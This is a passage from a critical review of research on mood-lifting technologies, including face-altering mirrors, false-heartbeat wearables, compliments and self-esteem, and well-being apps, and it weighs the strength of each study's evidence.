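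Among the remaining 19, negative feelings were stronger after the sad reflection than after the smiling one. Differences in positive feelings could have been due to chance. For a device meant to cheer people up, the comparison that matters is with the unaltered face, and neither altered face differed clearly from it on either measure. The sad face may have lowered people's spirits while the smiling face did nothing. On its *Incendiary reflection* page, the University of Tokyo says the system "can change emotional states", which is a generous reading of this result.

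In a second experiment, six people chose between pairs of scarves while the mirror altered their faces. On another day they chose again with the faces swapped. They switched to the scarf with the happier reflection 39.5 per cent of the time and away from it 4.8 per cent. But they also changed their minds 23.8 per cent of the time when the mirror altered nothing, and with six people the researchers could not tell whether the difference between 39.5 and 23.8 per cent was due to chance. The researchers still suggest installing the mirror in clothes-shop fitting rooms, where customers might not know about it.

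Members of the same laboratory later used false smiles in video calls. In *FaceShare* (Suzuki, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2017), whenever one person smiled, the software made the other appear to smile back. Six pairs of acquaintances rated these conversations as livelier than ordinary video calls, though they did not clearly enjoy them more. The people whose own faces the software had altered wanted most to keep talking. Suzuki and colleagues think these people's partners responded to the false smiles with real ones. If so, the lift came from a real person, as may have happened with the refrigerator and the Mood Meter.

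Average results may also hide large differences between people. Liang and colleagues had students recall personal memories while wearing glasses that drip water beside the nose like tears. Students who scored high on schizotypy, a trait that includes unusual perceptions, reported a much greater effect than low scorers, who reported little. Liang and colleagues link this to a less stable sense of which sensations belong to one's own body. False bodily signals may therefore affect some users far more than designers expect.

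### A slower pulse on the wrist

EmotionCheck and its successors are wearables that apply Valins's trick in reverse, giving the wearer a slow, false pulse to try to calm them. The best-studied successor is Doppel, a small disc worn on the inside of the wrist that vibrates like a heartbeat.

For *The calming effect of a new wearable device* (2017), participants prepared a speech they expected to give to strangers. All wore the device and believed it measured blood pressure, but it vibrated for only one group. That group's skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, rose less while they waited, and they reported less anxiety. They had no reason to expect a calming effect, so politeness or hope probably doesn't explain the result. But the comparison group felt no vibration, so any steady tap on the wrist might have soothed or distracted people, whether or not it resembled a heartbeat.

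A longer trial, *Evaluating Doppel’s impact on Anxiety and Focus amongst adults with ADHD* (2024), dealt with this problem. One group could set the vibration faster or slower than their own resting heart rate. The other group wore an identical device that vibrated at most once a minute, too slowly to be mistaken for a pulse. According to *Wearables in ADHD* (2025), a review of such devices, the trial had 49 participants aged 18 to 25, and both groups were less anxious and more focused after eight weeks, with no significant difference between them.

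This is the longest controlled test of any device in this section, and it found no evidence that the false heartbeat helps. It doesn't rule out a benefit, because with 49 people split into two groups, it had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Both groups improved, so without the second group the trial would have looked like a success for Doppel. People may have improved because they were wearing something that was supposed to help, or because high anxiety tends to fall over time.

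Shorter experiments have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues (2023) summarise one in which a slow heartbeat vibration changed how much people's heart rates varied but not their ratings of anxiety. In another, people found a slow heartbeat less calming than other natural-feeling vibrations. A simulated heartbeat may sometimes affect the body without making the wearer feel better.

### When showing people their stress makes it worse

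Diana MacLean and colleagues at Microsoft Research built MoodWings, a butterfly worn on the body that showed people their actual stress as it happened. Sensors measured the heart's electrical activity and the skin's conductance. The idea was that people who could see their stress rising would do something about it. According to *Anti-Anxiety Wearable*, an online summary of the study, users really liked the butterfly, but it made them measurably more stressed.

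A likely reason is that the display becomes one more thing to worry about. A person under pressure sees the signal, concludes that they are not coping, and grows more tense. The sensors detect this and the signal gets stronger, which is positive feedback in the engineering sense. The loop may be worse when people trust the machine more than themselves. Jones, Grip and Nabil (2023), in *Wear Your Heart on Your Sleeve*, note that people can treat such readings as an "authority" on their emotional state, and may find a heart rate shown as a number too revealing.

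An experiment with an umbrella provides some evidence for the loop. Chen and colleagues (2023) put sensors in the handle and lights in the canopy, and had the lights either mirror the holder's bodily state or show its opposite. People reported more arousal when the lights mirrored them. Their heart rates also varied less from beat to beat, which usually happens under stress. This suggests that a calming device should show a calmer state than the user's own, as false-pulse devices do, because an accurate display may be less soothing.

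Timing probably matters too. In *Wearable Sensors, Driving and the Visualization of Cardiovascular Stress During Everyday Life*, Dobbins and Fairclough showed drivers an interactive picture of their own stress data when they were not driving. The drivers' bodies later reacted less to heavy traffic. The study seems to have had only eight drivers, and the researchers cannot say whether the picture helped or just thinking about their stress did. Still, people have more time to think when looking back at a bad journey than when watching a butterfly in the middle of a stressful task.

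Feedback can also backfire when it seems to come from outside. *Designing for Affective Augmentation* (El Ali, 2023) describes a device that added heat and vibration to news videos. It did not change how 20 viewers rated the emotion of the news, and they were more comfortable without it. Some felt it threatened their control over their own reactions. Others thought it could help with negative emotions if they could control it.

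### Could small effects add up?

Supporters of these devices can argue that a small lift matters if it comes every day. Coles and colleagues give the example of someone who smiles in the mirror for five seconds each morning. They accept that such effects might accumulate into a meaningful change in well-being, but many of them, though not all, think it unlikely, because pleasant photographs have an effect of the same size and have never become a serious treatment. Coles made the same point about pictures of puppies in the Medical News Today article *Is faking a smile enough to improve your mood*.

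The comparison with puppies is persuasive but not conclusive, because few people have deliberately spent time with them every day. The harder problem is explaining how brief lifts in mood would add up. If each lift fades within minutes, smiling every morning for a year gives a person 365 pleasant moments but doesn't change the rest of the year. For well-being to rise by more than that, the smiles have to lead to something that lasts, such as a friendlier conversation or a habit of noticing one's mood.

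Hardly anyone has tested whether a device can lift mood this way. Keio University's *SmileWave*, a social network for sharing selfies, ran for two weeks with 38 people, whose smiles grew by an average of 15 per cent when they looked at each other's photographs. The researchers did not measure mood. Botulinum toxin injections, which weaken the frowning muscles for months, test the face's influence over a longer period. Liang and colleagues cite results suggesting that the injections could treat depression. But patients can usually tell that their forehead has stopped moving, so it is hard to rule out expectation as the cause of any improvement.

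A trial planned in Toronto comes closest to testing repeated smiles. *Functional electrical stimulation for major depressive disorder* (Gholamali Nezhad, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan to use electrodes to contract the smiling muscles of people with depression. In an earlier study without a control group, ten patients improved by an average of 8.1 points on a standard depression scale after ten sessions. The new trial will assign 60 patients at random to 20 sessions of either real stimulation or a weaker, scrambled version, and follow them for four weeks afterwards.

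Patients in both groups will watch comedy during the sessions and deliberately smile at least once a minute, so even a clear result will show only what the electrical current adds to smiling, not whether the morning smile itself lifts mood. With 30 people in each group, the trial would also probably miss an effect as small as the one Coles and colleagues found.

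## Does praise improve how people see themselves?

A compliment could have a lasting effect if the person comes to believe it. Someone complimented by a mirror, for example, might still think a little better of their looks the next time they feel low. Aslan and colleagues did not follow up with users of their Complimenting Mirror to see whether this happened. But psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to praise from each other and from themselves, and their results give some idea of what to expect from a machine.

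Praise clearly raises self-esteem in the moment. In *Neural correlates underlying change in state self-esteem*, 28 people rated themselves an average of 6.8 points higher after positive evaluations and 7.3 points lower after negative ones. *A boost in self-esteem after positive social evaluation* also reports that positive feedback from others raised mood and immediate self-esteem.

Lasting self-esteem is harder to change. *Self-esteem Interventions in Adults*, a meta-analysis, pools the results of 119 studies of attempts to raise adults' overall self-esteem. The average effect was d = 0.38, between small and medium. A single compliment would probably have a smaller effect.

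### Telling oneself "I'm a lovable person"

Self-help books have recommended self-praise since at least the 1950s. *Positive Self-Statements* (Wood, Perunovic and Lee, 2009) found that it can backfire for the people who seem to need it most.

National Geographic's *The peril of positive thinking* describes an experiment with 68 students, half with high self-esteem and half with low. The students spent four minutes writing down their thoughts and feelings, and half of each group also told themselves "I am a lovable person" every 15 seconds. The researchers then measured mood indirectly, with questions such as whether the student would like to go to a party. Students with high self-esteem felt somewhat better if they had repeated the sentence than if they had not, while those with low self-esteem felt worse.

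One explanation is that people accept claims fairly close to what they already believe, but think of reasons against claims that are too far from it and may end up more convinced of their original view. The students' notes fit this account. Those with high self-esteem mostly wrote thoughts that confirmed they were lovable, while those with low self-esteem were as likely to write that they were unlovable as that they were lovable. The difficulty of finding good examples may also discourage people. National Geographic cites a 1991 study by Norbert Schwarz, in which people who had to recall 12 occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves less assertive than people who had to recall only six.

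In another experiment, 116 students thought about the same sentence. Some looked only for ways it was true, and others looked for ways it was true and ways it was not. Students with low self-esteem felt better when they looked for both. They could have doubts without feeling that they had failed at the exercise.

Another explanation is self-verification theory, which the psychologist William Swann proposed in 1983. It holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when they think badly of themselves. A stable self-view helps a person predict how others will treat them and know how to act. On this account, flattery unsettles someone with low self-esteem because it suggests that they have misunderstood their place in the world.

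Both explanations are plausible, but the result they explain may not be real. Flynn and Bordieri (2020), in *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, repeated the experiment with about 225 people. Those who repeated a positive statement had the same mood and momentary self-esteem afterward as those who did not, regardless of their initial self-esteem. The original study had only about 17 students in each combination of self-esteem and instruction, too few to estimate an effect precisely. The newer result should therefore count for more, but an ordinary group of students may contain few people with very low self-esteem, so a harm limited to them would be easy to miss.

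In a second study, with 237 people, Flynn and Bordieri compared positive statements with writing about personal values. They found no difference between the two in mood, self-esteem or progress towards a goal, either immediately or three days later. But everyone did one exercise or the other, so both could have helped equally or done nothing.

### Giving people reasons to value themselves

Writing about values is part of a line of research that the psychologist Claude Steele began in the 1980s. His self-affirmation theory holds that people want to see themselves as adequate and worthy, and that they cope better with a threat to that view if they can remember what else matters to them. In the usual exercise, people choose a value such as friendship or honesty and write about why it is important. Because they supply the reasons themselves, they have less to argue with than in a slogan.

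The evidence on self-perception is more encouraging. *The impact of self-affirmation interventions on well-being* (2025) combined 129 tests from 67 articles, all with people from the general population rather than patients. The average effects were 0.32 on how people saw themselves, 0.29 on general well-being and 0.26 on social well-being. The benefits were still present at later measurements, which is unusual among results on positive feedback. Self-perception improved more in adults than in adolescents.

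However, these averages combine several kinds of exercise. Fraser (2026) reports in *The complex science of positive affirmations, and why they occasionally backfire* that some participants wrote positive affirmations and others said them aloud. The result therefore cannot show that slogans work as well as writing about values. It is even weaker evidence for a mirror's compliments, since the person hearing them does no exercise. Fraser suggests that people in distress may do better with self-compassion, such as telling themselves "this is hard", than with upbeat phrases. A machine could also prompt self-compassion, which would not require the person to believe anything flattering.

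### When the praise comes from someone else

Research on receiving compliments is a better guide to what machines can do than research on repeating slogans, because hearing a compliment doesn't require a person to vouch for it, as repeating a slogan does.

*The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar and Swann, 2020) describes experiments in which people chose to spend time with either an evaluator who had judged them favourably or one who had judged them unfavourably. When people with negative self-views thought aloud as they chose, they were at first pleased by the favourable judgement but then began to doubt it, and they tended to choose the critic, who seemed to know them better. When the researchers hurried people or had them rehearse a phone number while choosing, even those with negative self-views preferred the favourable evaluator. Checking praise against one's view of oneself takes time and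 attention, whereas enjoying it takes hardly any thought.

Kwang and Swann (2010) pooled the research on this conflict in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* For each kind of response, they estimated how strongly people favoured positive feedback in general and how strongly they favoured feedback that matched their view of themselves. The results are correlations (r), where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium.

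| Type of response | Preference for positive feedback | Preference for feedback that fits the self-view |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings, such as mood and anxiety | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Judgements, such as who deserves credit for a success | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Choice of feedback or evaluator | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, people with a poor view of themselves still feel better after praise than after criticism, but they are less inclined to believe the praise (Seih and colleagues, 2013). Swann had reason to want his own theory to do well, yet the results on feelings favour the rival theory. The advantage of fit on judgements is also less general than it appears in the table. When people judged only whether feedback was accurate, the two preferences were about equally strong, at 0.31 and 0.33.

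This pattern closely resembles how people responded to the Complimenting Mirror when they smiled at remarks they did not believe. If people can enjoy a compliment without believing it, that may explain why a study can find a better mood after praise but no change in self-image.

Praise can be unpleasant too. Ashokkumar and Swann cite a 2013 experiment in which positive feedback caused people with negative self-views to show signs of threat, including in their blood pressure, while negative feedback energised them. In two studies of married couples, people with negative self-views were less committed to a spouse who thought highly of them. But people who were dating preferred a partner who thought highly of them, whatever they thought of themselves. Kwang and Swann think this is because people want to be seen accurately only once they are fairly sure they won't be rejected.

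It is unclear which of these cases a machine resembles. A mirror cannot leave its owner, so the theory might predict that the owner will feel free to doubt its praise, as married people do with a spouse's. But a spouse's mistaken admiration is unsettling because the spouse's opinion matters and the couple have to live together. Someone who thinks a mirror has no opinions can dismiss its praise.

People with low self-esteem find a compliment easier to accept when they think about it in certain ways. In a 2007 study, Denise Marigold and colleagues asked them to recall a compliment from their partner and write about why their partner admired them, taking the admiration for granted. Participants felt happier and thought better of themselves and the relationship, and the effects were still there two weeks later. Later research by David Kille and colleagues found that reflecting on the broad meaning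 of a compliment can backfire, because the compliment then conflicts with what the person believes about themselves. People with low self-esteem enjoyed a compliment as much as anyone else when they thought of it concretely, as a remark about one thing they had done.

Ashokkumar and Swann acknowledge that such methods have so far shown only short-term effects, and that psychologists know little about how to improve self-esteem permanently. Marigold's method also depends on a partner who really admires the person. A machine such as a mirror could ask people why it admires them, but that question has no good answer.

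### Compliments on looks

Praise for someone's appearance carries a risk that praise for their generosity does not, because it draws attention to how they look. Objectification theory, which Barbara Fredrickson and Tomi-Ann Roberts set out in 1997, explains why this attention might be harmful. Women grow up in a culture that often treats their bodies as things to look at and evaluate, and many come to judge their own bodies as an observer would, a habit called self-objectification. Someone with this habit keeps checking how she looks, which researchers call body surveillance, and feels ashamed when her body falls short of the ideal.

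Researchers often measure self-objectification by having people rank ten attributes of their bodies by importance. Five are visible, such as weight and sex appeal, and five are not, such as health and energy. People who rank the visible ones first score high, but they are not necessarily unhappy with their bodies. Kahalon, Shnabel and Becker (2018), in *Don't Bother Your Pretty Little Head*, point out that a woman who posts pictures of herself in a swimsuit may score high and be proud of how she looks.

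According to the theory, a compliment can please a woman and still do harm, because hearing "You look lovely" also makes her aware that someone is judging her looks. Tiggemann and Boundy tested this in 2008 with 96 women. A female assistant told some of them, "I was just looking and I really like your top," and did not compliment the others. The compliment reduced negative mood among the women overall, but it also increased body shame among those high in self-objectification. Half of the women were in a room with bathroom scales, fashion magazine covers and two full-length mirrors, and the compliment improved mood there as it did in an ordinary room.

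Fea and Brannon (2006), in *Self-objectification and compliment type*, found a more straightforward benefit. They put 185 women through a mock evaluation of their appearance and an interview. Each woman then heard "You are a very nice-looking person", "You sound like a nice person", or something neutral. Among women high in self-objectification, either compliment reduced negative mood. Fea and Brannon suggest that these women's self-esteem depended heavily on other people's approval, so any approval was a relief, though they describe the relief as temporary.

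Both experiments found that compliments improved the mood of women high in self-objectification. The later one also found an increase in shame, and the same compliment may have caused both effects. But one experiment with 96 women is weak evidence for a harm that appeared in only some of them. The experiments disagree about women low in self-objectification, since Fea and Brannon found no improvement in their mood.

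Surveys are harder to interpret. Calogero, Herbozo and Thompson (2009), in *Complimentary Weightism*, asked 220 college women about comments on their looks. How often the women received compliments did not predict how they felt about their bodies. But the better they felt about receiving compliments, the more they monitored their bodies and the less satisfied they were with them. This could mean that enjoyable compliments teach women to monitor their bodies, or equally that women who already worry about their looks are more pleased by compliments.

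In a more recent experiment, Navrange and Engeln (2024), in *The Impact of Appearance Compliments on Women's Mood and Self-Objectification*, had 219 women write about a remembered compliment from a man on their looks, one from a man on their competence, or a nice view. Those who wrote about the compliment on their looks felt more disgust and anger and self-objectified more. These results probably differ from those of the earlier experiments largely because of what the women remembered. Asked to recall a man commenting on her looks, a woman may well think of a stranger in the street or a colleague who made her uncomfortable, rather than a kind remark about her top.

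Who gives the compliment and where therefore both matter. Kahalon, Becker and Shnabel (2022), in *Appearance comments presented as compliments at work*, found that women judged these comments less appropriate than men did, especially when the comments were sexualised. A mirror has no sexual interest in anyone, so people may feel less disgust at its compliments. But its camera still records them, and its makers have decided which features to praise.

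Compliments on looks may also distract people. In one of the 2018 experiments by Kahalon and colleagues, 73 women and 75 men received comments on their CVs from a fictitious careers adviser. For some, the adviser added a compliment based on the attached photograph. The compliment improved mood among those high in self-objectification, but both women and men who received it did worse on a maths test. Tiggemann and Boundy had earlier found no such effect on reasoning, perhaps because complimenting someone's top is milder than complimenting their face. If the distraction is real, a mirror that compliments people's looks before an exam could lower their marks.

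Compliments can also affect bystanders. VICE's *When Compliments Just Make You Feel... Worse* reports that teenage girls often felt worse about themselves when people praised their looks online. But Nikol Kvardová, who led the research, describes a slightly different effect, in which girls become less satisfied with their bodies after seeing such comments alongside pictures of thin and muscular people. This second effect is more relevant to a mirror in a museum, where the next person in the queue hears what it says to the person in front, than to one in a bedroom.

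### Telling people to love their bodies

Some messages ask people to approve of themselves instead of offering approval. Legault and Sago (2022), in *When body positivity falls flat*, used self-determination theory to predict which of these messages would help. They wrote three messages about body acceptance and paired each with the same picture of an average-sized model. The first told women that they should accept themselves to be happy. The second presented acceptance as the woman's own free choice, which supports her autonomy. The third conveyed that other people accept her as she is, which supports relatedness. A fourth message promoted thinness.

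In the clearest test, 401 American women each saw one message. On a scale from 1 to 4, momentary self-esteem rose by 0.64 points after the message about choice and by 0.69 after the message about acceptance by others. It did not change reliably after the message telling women to accept themselves, and it fell by 0.21 after the one about thinness. In a smaller experiment with 52 students, the two supportive messages also reduced body shame and body surveillance, while the pressuring message had no clear effect on either.

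The size of the benefit is uncertain. In two experiments where each woman saw all four messages, the supportive ones raised self-esteem by only 0.14 to 0.21 points. Seeing contrasting messages one after another may have blurred their effects. The women also rated themselves immediately after reading a message whose purpose was obvious, so some of the rise may be agreement with the message. The difference between the messages is more convincing than the size of the rise, because the pressuring message was just as obviously meant to be positive but had much less effect.

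"You should love the way you look" is therefore a poor message for a machine to give, because it turns self-acceptance into another standard that a person can fail to meet. The MIT smile display had a similar effect on one visitor, who felt it was forcing happiness on them. The message about acceptance by others worked well, but a mirror would have no basis for telling someone that their friends accept them.

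### Praise for the person, the work and the masterpiece

The best-known advice on how to word praise comes from research with children. In *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (1998), Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck had ten- and eleven-year-olds solve a set of puzzles and told them all that they had done very well. They added "You must be smart at these problems" for some children and "You must have worked hard at these problems" for others. About two-thirds of the children praised for being smart then preferred tasks that would let them look good over tasks they would learn from, compared with fewer than one in ten of those praised for effort. The researchers next gave everyone a much harder set and told them they had done badly. On a final set as easy as the first, the children praised for being smart did worse than they had on the first set, while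 those praised for effort did better.

Mueller and Dweck's explanation for this is that praise teaches children how to interpret failure. Children who learn that they succeeded because they are smart take failure to mean they aren't, while those who learn that they succeeded through effort take it to mean they should try harder. Melissa Kamins and Dweck (1999) extended the idea to younger children, who acted out stories with dolls. Some heard praise for the person, such as "You're a good girl", and others for the process (their effort or method), such as "You found a good way to do it." When something went wrong in a later story, the children who had heard praise for the person judged themselves more harshly.

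In *On Feeding Those Hungry for Praise* (2014), Eddie Brummelman and colleagues had about 300 children play a computer game that the children believed someone was monitoring over the internet. Some read "Wow, you're great!" and others read "Wow, you did a great job!" When they lost, the children who had read that they were great felt more ashamed, particularly if they had low self-esteem. The researchers also found that adults were more inclined to give this kind of praise to children with low self-esteem, presumably because they hoped it would help.

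The same researchers studied inflated praise, which goes well beyond what the work deserves. In a science museum, 240 children copied a Van Gogh painting and received a note that they thought came from a professional painter. The note called their drawing "beautiful" or "incredibly beautiful", or gave no praise. The children then chose which pictures to copy next. After inflated praise, children with low self-esteem avoided the difficult pictures, while those with high self-esteem were more willing to try them. Brummelman and colleagues think inflated praise sets a standard that children with low self-esteem don't want to risk falling below.

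A later study by the group followed 120 Dutch families. Parents' inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem in their children over time, and more narcissism in children whose self-esteem was already high. Ordinary praise predicted neither, and there was no sign that it produced a lasting change in self-esteem. Other differences between the families could explain these results, but the study is one of the few that measured self-esteem for long enough to detect a lasting change.

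Later evidence for these findings is mixed. Yue Li and Timothy Bates (2019) repeated the puzzle experiment with several hundred Chinese schoolchildren and found that praise for intelligence had little or no effect on how they performed after a setback. There is some support for process praise. Elizabeth Gunderson and colleagues (2013) recorded 53 toddlers at home and found that the larger the share of their parents' praise that was about effort or method, the more the children believed five years later that people can improve their abilities. Those parents probably differed in other ways too, which may explain some of the result. The evidence on inflated praise comes largely from one group of researchers. The advice to praise effort and avoid extravagant praise is easy to follow, but its benefits are probably smaller than the early experiments suggested.

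These children were also in a different situation from an adult at a mirror. In most of the experiments, the harm appeared after a child failed or had to choose a new challenge. An adult who is told they look elegant usually has no such test ahead, unless they are on their way to a party or a first date.

### What to expect from "You look elegant"

A compliment could change how someone sees themselves only if it differs from their current view, but they are more likely to doubt such a compliment than one that matches what they already believe. This makes it hard for a single remark to improve anyone's self-image, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

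Someone who is fairly content with their looks will probably enjoy hearing "You look elegant" but think no differently of themselves an hour later. Research on feedback between people provides good evidence that they would enjoy it. The lack of a lasting effect is a reasonable guess, because raising self-esteem by other means takes a lot of work.

A person with low self-esteem will probably also enjoy a mirror's praise at first. They are likely to doubt it if they have time to think, so a museum visitor with a queue behind them may leave happier than someone who hears the same words alone at home every morning. The failed replication of Wood and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to expect much harm from one remark. Repeated praise could be worse if the person argues with it each time, but nobody seems to have tested this with a mirror.

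For a woman high in self-objectification, the compliment may improve her mood but also make her more ashamed of her body. A mood questionnaire would record only the improvement. She may also be the most likely to want such a mirror, since she cares most about its feedback. Most of this research involved female students in their late teens and twenties, so predictions for men or older people are less certain.

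Better wording could help a little. According to National Geographic, Wood suggests that people make specific claims that are hard to dispute, such as "I choose good gifts for people" instead of "I'm a generous person". By the same reasoning, "That scarf goes well with your coat" should be easier to accept than "You look elegant", and it gives the person credit for a choice. "You look absolutely incredible" would be riskier for someone who doubts their looks. Unlike a mirror, a chatbot can go on to give flattering reasons, which may inflate its users' ratings of themselves.

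However, even a carefully worded compliment can draw attention to a person's looks. In Tiggemann and Boundy's experiment, a mild, specific compliment about a top increased body shame. Praising something other than looks might work better, since Fea and Brannon found that "You sound like a nice person" also improved mood. But their assistant said this after an interview, and a mirror that has only detected someone's coat has no basis for the same compliment.

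## Do well-being apps have effects that last?

Unlike receiving a compliment, using a well-being app takes a few minutes' work most days. Researchers have tested such programmes in well over a hundred randomised trials, far more thoroughly than they have tested talking mirrors or smiling refrigerators. By the end of a programme, users usually feel somewhat better than people who did nothing, but the evidence that they still feel better months later is much weaker.

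### What the programmes ask people to do

*Seeing the “Big” Picture* (Carpenter, Crutchley and colleagues, 2016) describes Happify, a website and app that offers hundreds of variations on 58 activities. In one, users write down three things that went well that day and why they were grateful for them. In another, they sit on a park bench and pay attention to the sounds and smells. In a third, they set a goal for the week that "terrifies you just a bit". They can also do kind deeds or write letters of thanks. Users do much of this away from the screen and report back afterwards.

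Newer apps add conversation. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested one called Flourish in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*. The app first asks users how they feel. A chatbot called Sunnie then talks with them and suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal or giving someone a compliment. The app awards badges for each session and sends users a weekly report on their moods.

Apps for depression and anxiety are based more on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to question gloomy thoughts and return to activities they avoid. Early therapy chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa led users through scripted exchanges. More recent chatbots, such as Therabot, use a language model to write their replies.

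*Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) catalogued the techniques used in 169 app trials. Programmes combined nearly seven techniques on average, most often information about mental health, relaxation and mindfulness. Scheduling activities was among the techniques most strongly associated with improvement in depression, and facing feared situations was among the strongest for anxiety. Gratitude and thinking about one's strengths, which are closer to positive feedback, had some of the weakest associations. These comparisons are rough because the trials did not assign techniques at random. The analysis also covered only depression and anxiety, not happiness.

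### Why the gain might wear off

People get used to pleasant changes. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation and have compared it to a treadmill since Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell described it in 1971. Someone who gets a pay rise is delighted at first, but the new salary soon becomes normal and they start comparing it with a higher one. An app could lose its effect in the same way. A user's thirtieth gratitude note may repeat the first few, and a new badge means less to someone who already has twenty.

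The benefits of exercises may last longer than those of a pay rise, because a person can vary the exercises. Frequency may matter too. In an experiment that Sonja Lyubomirsky and colleagues reported in 2005, students who counted their blessings once a week for six weeks became happier, but those who did it three times a week did not. Perhaps the students who did it more often got used to it. If so, apps that reward daily streaks could be speeding up adaptation.

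A benefit can also fade because people stop doing the exercises. The Happify users in Carpenter and colleagues' study made about five visits a week at the start and fewer than one by the eighth week. To distinguish adaptation from quitting, researchers would have to follow people who keep doing the exercises, but those people are unusual.

### Better than nothing, or better than something else?

The most useful recent evidence is *Impacts of digital third-wave interventions for adults on wellbeing and mental health* (Gordon, Kemp and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 147 randomised trials with 26,391 people. "Third-wave" programmes, such as mindfulness courses and acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), teach people to notice difficult feelings without fighting them and to act on what they value. People followed the programmes through apps, websites, chatbots or video calls, typically for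 seven weeks. In more than half of the trials, participants had guidance from a person.

Some trials compared the programme with an inactive control, usually a waiting list. Others used an active control, such as a different digital programme or another psychological treatment. The table gives the effect sizes (g), where positive numbers mean improvement.

| Outcome | When measured | Against inactive controls | Against active controls |
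|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | End of programme | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Well-being | Up to 3 months later | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Depression | End of programme | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Depression | Up to 3 months later | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Stress | End of programme | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Stress | Up to 3 months later | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Within three months, people who had done one of these programmes had about the same well-being as people who had done something else. The programmes may still be useful, since the alternatives may have helped too. The similar results suggest that much of the benefit comes from things many programmes share, such as attention, hope and a regular time to think about one's life.

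The comparison with a waiting list is more relevant to someone choosing between an app and nothing, but it probably overstates the app's benefit. People on a waiting list know they are going without the app and may put off other ways of helping themselves.

Few trials took later measurements. Seven measured well-being between three and six months after the programme and found an average effect of 0.12, which could be chance. Only three measured it after more than six months, all testing ACT programmes with a human guide. Their average effect was 0.20, just distinguishable from zero. The effect on depression lasted somewhat better, at 0.30 between three and six months, so programmes may be better at relieving distress for a while than at making people happier in the long term. But the five trials that tracked depression for longer found an effect of only 0.08, with a wide margin of error.

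The effects also vary widely around these averages. Gordon and colleagues estimate that the effect on well-being in a new setting could fall between −0.34 and 1.07. They judged only three of the 147 trials to have a low risk of bias. One trial reported an implausibly large effect of more than five standard deviations, and removing it lowers the average effect on well-being at the end of a programme from 0.36 to 0.30.

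Other reviews have similar findings. Tomczyk and Ewert (2025) reviewed positive-psychology exercises that people do in daily life, for instance when an app prompts them, in *Positive changes in daily life?*. The effect was 0.29 on positive emotion at the end of the exercises and 0.21 on well-being at follow-up, but each figure comes from only five or six studies. The first is of borderline statistical significance and the second could easily be due to chance, though Tomczyk and Ewert call both effects "clinically significant". *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* reports an average effect on symptoms of 0.33 for self-guided apps that are publicly available and 0.45 for those that are not. The difference may be due to chance, but the lower figure is the relevant one for someone browsing an app store. According to *Mapping the evidence base of positive psychology interventions*,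 a 2026 review that also covers programmes without an app, only 18 per cent of studies followed people for more than six months.

### From twelve weeks to seven days

Longer programmes might build habits that short ones cannot. ENHANCE, a course in happiness skills, takes 36 to 48 hours over 12 weeks, in person or online. Guevarra, Park and colleagues (2025) summarise its results in *Scaling a Brief Digital Well-Being Intervention (the Big Joy Project)*. Compared with a waiting list, the course raised well-being by 0.30 and positive emotion by 0.46, and lowered stress by 0.55. An effect of 0.30 puts the average participant above about 62 per cent of the waiting list, which is a modest gain for about 40 hours' work unless it lasts. In another researcher's five-week version, well-being rose by 0.37 from start to finish, compared with 0.67 in the full course.

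The Big Joy Project lasted only seven days. Each morning, participants got an email with an activity of five to ten minutes, such as asking someone about a proud moment, listing things they were grateful for, or watching a video of Yosemite and writing about what they felt. Average well-being rose from 6.09 to 7.14 on a scale from 0 to 10, an effect of 0.48 by the before-and-after measure. Guevarra and colleagues call this gain "remarkably" close to those from much longer programmes.

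The project had no control group, however, so the 0.48 includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. About 400 people answered both surveys without recording a single activity, and they also improved on most measures, by 0.11 to 0.23. They chose to skip the activities, so they are not a proper control group, but their improvement suggests that some of the gain had other causes. People who did more activities improved more, perhaps because the activities work, or perhaps because people who are already cheering up find them easier to do.

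Of the 48,789 people who agreed to take part, only 36 per cent completed both surveys. The final survey covered the week of the programme, so it does not show whether any benefit lasted in the months after. Guevarra and colleagues say the next step is a randomised trial.

In a trial of the app Flourish, Cachia and colleagues assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app for six weeks or to join a waiting list. At the end, the app users reported more positive emotion, with an effect size of 0.33. Part of this difference came from the app users becoming calmer, and part from the other students' sense of well-being declining during the term. Negative emotion, depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. The researchers took no measurements after the six weeks, so the trial doesn't show whether the difference lasted. They also compared the app only with a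 waiting list.

Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and holds shares. The three authors who recruited students and collected the data declare no conflicts of interest. The team also registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the flattering results later.

### Who is left after eight weeks?

Happify's own records cover far more people than any trial. Carpenter and colleagues analysed 152,747 users who had filled in the app's well-being questionnaire at least twice. Positive emotion, on a 100-point scale, appeared to rise steadily:

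| Time | Users reporting | Average positive emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 152,747 | 38.56 |
| 2 weeks | 148,740 | 42.46 |
| 4 weeks | 52,177 | 45.29 |
| 6 weeks | 25,435 | 47.46 |
| 8 weeks | 15,140 | 49.03 |

The average rose by 10.47 points, but only 9.9 per cent of the users were still reporting at the end. Suppose those who stayed gained 10.47 points each and those who left gained nothing. The average gain for everyone who started would then be

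10.47 × 15,140 ÷ 152,747 ≈ 1.04 points

A further 568,205 people filled in the questionnaire only once. If they gained nothing either, the average drops to about 0.2.

The larger figure probably overstates how much individuals improved, because it compares everyone at the start with the few who remained at the end. If unhappier users left sooner, the average would rise without anyone feeling better. There is some sign of this, since users who went on to write at least 500 words in the app scored 48.63 on their first questionnaire, about nine points above the rest. Carpenter and colleagues also used a statistical model that follows each person's own scores, and still estimated a gain of about 11 points. But the model has no later scores for people who left, so it in effect assumes that they carried on much like similar people who stayed.

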